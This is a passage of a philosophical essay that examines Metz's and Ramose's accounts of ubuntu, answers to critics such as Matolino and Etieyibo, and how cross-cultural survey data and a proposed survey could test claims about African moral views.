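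Metz describes this principle as one that most Africans "ought to believe", given judgments they already accept. He does not claim that most of them hold it, so interviews in which nobody had heard of it would not refute him. But his argument requires those judgments to be common in Africa, and he relies mainly on African philosophers and on anthropologists to show that they are. In *Ubuntu as a Moral Theory*, a reply to four critics, he concedes that his argument applies to ordinary Africans only if "the literati substantially reflect their views".

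The judgment about retribution is the easiest to doubt. Farland (2007), in *'African Intuitions' and Moral Theory*, questioned whether Metz had started from judgments of the right kind and pointed out that the Zulu had sometimes executed murderers. Metz replied that they might have done so to deter others or to protect the community from angry ancestors. That is possible, and he had never claimed that Africans have no retributive feelings at all. But he had named reconciliation as the alternative to retribution, and executing a murderer rules out reconciling him with the community. Gade also found nineteenth- and early twentieth-century reports of death sentences for witchcraft, murder, theft and incest. The writers may have misunderstood what they saw, but their reports make it harder to assume that African justice was always about mending relationships.

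Metz also chose six of his judgments because they distinguish Africans from Westerners, so they may not be the ones that matter most to Africans. He thinks Africans and Westerners share many more judgments than the six he listed as common to both. Hofstede's conditions for a valid national character had a similar effect, because they excluded anything that people value everywhere.

### Ramose's account and his objection

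In *African Philosophy through Ubuntu* (1999), the South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose divides the word *ubuntu* into *ubu-*, which he takes to evoke being in general, and *-ntu*, where being takes a particular form. Kagame had also built a philosophy on *-ntu*, but took it to mean being in general. Ramose reads the proverb as a command to become human by recognising the humanity of others and establishing humane relations with them. He also holds that in traditional African thought nobody is a person by birth. A human being becomes a person by passing through stages and rituals that the community prescribes, and until then people call the individual "it".

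Ramose speaks as an insider, but he learned philosophy in Catholic seminaries and European universities. According to the University of Hildesheim's *ubuntu beyond the canon* (2026), it troubled him that he excelled in Latin while his schooling did not recognize his mother tongue. He taught Western philosophy in Europe during his political exile and wrote the first draft of his book there. His account of personhood relies partly on the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti. He is still an insider, and this experience may have shown him what European philosophers had overlooked. But his account did not come from birth alone, and Mchunu, who is equally an insider, told Gade that a person need not have undergone rituals to be *umuntu*.

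In *Better see than look at Ramose* (2022), Ramose separates *ubu-ntu*, a philosophical concept, from everyday "ubuntu". His account therefore doesn't depend on Zulu speakers having a theory of being in mind when they praise a kind neighbour, but he also can't use their praise as evidence for the theory.

Ramose attacked Metz's project in *But Hans Kelsen was not born in Africa* (2007). Kelsen was an Austrian jurist who traced the validity of every law in a legal system to one basic norm, and Ramose thought Metz was looking for something similar in ethics. He argued that African ethics does not need such a norm, and that the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu and the Congolese theologian Bénézet Bujo had implicitly rejected the search for one as un-African. He also objected to separating "moral anthropology", which describes what a people believe, from moral theory.

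Metz answered that looking for one principle does not commit him to an unchanging African essence. Africans' judgments might turn out to need several principles, but nobody can know this without first searching hard for one. He also pointed out that Wiredu had proposed a basic principle for the Akan people of Ghana, sympathetic impartiality, which Wiredu thought was the logical basis of the golden rule. This is a good answer to the charge that the search is un-African, since an African philosopher had found something of the kind among his own people. Metz admits that he should have discussed Wiredu's principle, but says it could not have been the one he was looking for, partly because he wanted a principle that differs from those dominant in the West. This is a weakness in his project, because if the Akan do put the golden rule first, a search for what is distinctively African would exclude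 it.

Ramose had also objected that Metz's theory can't claim to be African because Metz defends it by strictly analytic methods. Metz compared the theory to a South African plant with healing powers, which would still be a South African remedy if Western scientists proved that it worked. The comparison shows that a method from one place can establish something about another. But the plant heals whatever anybody thinks of it, whereas Metz calls his theory African because it explains what Africans think. His principle is more like a drug that a chemist has made from several plants, which may work very well but which the people who use the plants might not recognise.

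These objections concern what Metz says, and they would be just as strong if a Zulu philosopher had written the article. In *Humanness and Harmony*, Allais (2022), a colleague of Metz's who knows analytic philosophy well, questions in what sense his theory is African. *How not to ground an African moral theory* points out that Metz refuses to base ethics on metaphysics but derives people's moral status from properties they have, and asks whether he is rejecting only African metaphysics.

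Other critics are concerned with who is speaking. Etieyibo (2016), in *African Philosophy in the Eyes of the West*, calls Metz's presentation of ubuntu brilliant but uses it to illustrate a culturally imperialistic way of doing African philosophy. Gade had found that only four of the 23 articles in the *South African Journal of Philosophy* containing the word "ubuntu" had African authors. If readers learn about ubuntu mostly from people who did not grow up with it, Africans have less say in what the word comes to mean. That is a reason for editors to publish more African philosophers, and perhaps for others to "move over", as Native writers asked the Canadian author in Alcoff's essay to do. The shortage of African authors isn't evidence, however, that any of Metz's twelve judgments is rare in Africa.

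The two complaints overlap in that Metz decides which judgments count as African and which writers to trust about them. A philosopher who had grown up speaking Zulu might have chosen differently. But others can check his choices by asking more people.

Metz has since defended the theory against Kantian and utilitarian ethics in *A Relational Moral Theory*, a book that Andanda and Düwell (2024) discuss. If he convinces people everywhere that it is the right account of morality, they will have reason to follow it regardless of how many Africans agree with it.

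### Whether ubuntu serves an elite

Bernard Matolino, who had accused Tempels of racialism, argued with Wenceslaus Kwindingwi that it was time to give up ubuntu. According to Metz's *Just the beginning for ubuntu* (2014), they held that political elites invoke it for bad purposes, such as narrowing the debate about how best to live, and that its ideals suited only a pre-modern age that had passed. African philosophers were thus criticizing the politicians' use of ubuntu, much as Asian critics had challenged Lee.

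Boele van Hensbroek (2001) gave some earlier support for the first claim in *African Renaissance and Ubuntu Philosophy*, where he observed that ubuntu did better among business managers than in pubs and in debates among friends. He recalled that several African leaders of the 1970s had formulated national philosophies, which ended up justifying the rule of new elites. He also complained that texts on ubuntu made many factual statements about African cultures without data, though he gave no data for his own remark about pubs.

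Metz replied that ubuntu was defensible both as an ethical theory and as a way of life, and that it had a role in modern conditions. He is right that misuse by politicians does not discredit a moral idea, since they misuse freedom and justice too. His theory could even be used against a president who invoked ubuntu to silence critics, because it favours consensus, and silencing people does not produce real consensus. Matolino (2015), in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu*, was not persuaded.

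The dispute does not settle how widely people hold the value. An elite could exploit a value that most people share, and would have good reason to choose one. Mlanjeni and Hlokofa were not part of an elite, and both explained ubuntu without a philosopher's help. But they belonged to a support group that had worked with the Commission, so they may have picked up some of their vocabulary from its public discussions. Gade did not ask them where they had learned it.

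### Setting ubuntu beside the country scores

Hofstede gave South Africa an individualism score of 65, well above Japan's 46 but below the United States' 91. A reader who has just learned that ubuntu is the majority's heritage may conclude that either the survey or the judges and philosophers were wrong.

Hofstede's South African respondents were white employees of IBM, at a time when white people were less than a fifth of the population. The Constitutional Court attributed ubuntu to the majority, and Metz explicitly excludes white Afrikaners from what he means by African ethics, so Hofstede and the philosophers were describing different groups. The mismatch is evidence only against the label "South Africa", not against the philosophers or the accuracy with which Hofstede measured his own respondents. GLOBE avoided this mistake by sampling black and white South African managers separately,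 and it placed the white managers among its seven English-speaking samples. But black and white managers alike may be more competitive than the people who work for them.

Researchers such as Minkov have since rebuilt the individualism scale with new questions and new respondents. A revised score for South Africa could be much lower than 65 even if no South African had become less individualist. Because the researchers changed both the questions and the respondents, nobody can tell from the two scores alone how much of the difference comes from each.

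A sample of black South Africans would solve only part of the problem, because Hofstede's questions had little to do with ubuntu. His individualism score came from what employees wanted in a job. It rose if they gave relatively high importance to challenging work, freedom to do the job in their own way, and enough time for personal or family life, and fell if they gave more weight to training, good physical conditions and the chance to use their skills. A black clerk who wanted to be home in time to look after his parents would therefore have raised South Africa's individualism score. A mismatch between that score and the philosophers' accounts of ubuntu would not count against the philosophers, who had made no claims about training or office conditions. Hofstede could reasonably reply that he meant the scale for comparing countries, but it does not measure how much people care about one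 another.

Some survey questions could test Metz's account more directly. Suppose researchers asked a random sample of black South Africans whether it is wrong to remain childless by choice, and only 15 per cent said yes. Metz includes a judgment of this kind among his twelve, so the result would count against him, provided the translation was sound. It might not refute his claim that Africans hold the judgment *more often* than Westerners, because the figure in Denmark could be 5 per cent. But he also says that those Africans find the judgment uncontroversial, which would be hard to maintain if 85 per cent of a large African population rejected it.

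Language causes a different difficulty. The World Values Survey asks whether most people can be trusted, and a Zulu translator would naturally write *abantu* for "people", which respondents could take to mean either black people or everyone. Imagine that 40 of 100 respondents trust black people but not white people, and the other 60 trust hardly anyone. The 40 will say yes if they take *abantu* to mean black people, but may say no if they take it to mean everyone. The national figure could therefore change by 40 points even if people trusted exactly the same groups as before. A mismatch that arose this way would be evidence of a fault in the question. Researchers could check for this problem using other answers, because the survey has also asked since its 2005–2009 wave how far respondents trust particular groups, such as their neighbours, people they meet for the first time and people of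 another nationality. Someone who says that most people can be trusted but distrusts everyone they meet for the first time probably has a narrower group in mind.

Even if everyone understood the question, low trust would be poor evidence against ubuntu. A woman who has been robbed twice may admire people who take in strangers and still lock her door. Tutu explained that saying someone has ubuntu is high praise, and people seldom praise what everybody does. Survey questions about what respondents themselves want or whom they trust don't measure what they admire. A mismatch between the survey results and the philosophers' account therefore counts against neither, unless the philosophers claimed that most people live up to the ideal.

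If 70 per cent of black South Africans wanted the state to execute murderers, this would not affect the Constitutional Court's ruling, since Chaskalson had already allowed for such a majority. Whether it counted against Metz's account of ubuntu would depend on their reasons. If they said that a person with real ubuntu would spare the murderer, but that they were too frightened of crime to do so, the ideal would be much as Metz describes it. If they said that ubuntu itself permits the execution because a murderer is no longer a person, they would be agreeing with Mchunu's villagers. A yes-or-no question about the death penalty would not distinguish between these two views.

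### A fair test

Before collecting answers, the researchers would have to agree with the philosophers on what is being tested and which results would count against it. Metz could commit to his six "African" judgments. Ramose could say whether he expects ordinary speakers to think that personhood has to be earned, or whether that idea belongs only to *ubu-ntu*, the philosophical concept. If he chose the second, the survey would not test his theory.

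The researchers would then draw a random sample of black South Africans from towns and villages, in all the main languages, instead of finding people through a royal house or a support group. With 1,000 respondents, they could estimate the share who hold a view to within about 3 percentage points, which Gade could not do with fifty informants chosen for variety. They would also need to survey white South Africans and people in a few Western countries, because several of the claims are about differences between groups. Native speakers should help to write the questions from the start, as the Chinese scholars did for Bond, and to interpret the answers, which those scholars did not do.

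Interviewers could begin by asking what makes someone a good person, without mentioning ubuntu. If hardly anyone brought up the word or anything like it, that would support the view that ubuntu is mainly talked about in speeches and management courses. Later they could read out several short accounts of ubuntu, including Metz's, Wiredu's golden rule and one or two that nobody has proposed, and ask respondents which comes closest to their own understanding. The interviewers should not know which accounts are genuine. Respondents who accepted every account, as Sister Carmela's listeners in Ituri might have done, would be easy to spot.

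Stories would be better than abstract questions for finding out what people think ubuntu requires. Metz quotes the anti-apartheid leader Walter Sisulu as saying that ubuntu expects a man with two cows to give away the second cow's milk if the first gives him enough. The Luo cattle owners Mbuya described were less generous, since they kept the cows and got herdsmen in return. Researchers could tell respondents about a man who sells the second cow's milk while his neighbour's children go hungry, then ask whether he is doing wrong, what they would do in his place, and what most people around them would think of him. The answers would distinguish the respondents' ideal from their own preference and from the value they perceive in those around them.

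The researchers could also vary the neighbour at random, telling each respondent about a relative, a black stranger, a white stranger or a man who had served a sentence for murder. With 250 people in each group, a difference of more than about 9 percentage points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. If people blamed the owner equally in all four versions, their idea of ubuntu would be close to the respect for every human being that Mokgoro found in it. If they blamed him only when the hungry children were his relatives, they might be expressing family loyalty, which people also value in many countries that have no word for ubuntu.
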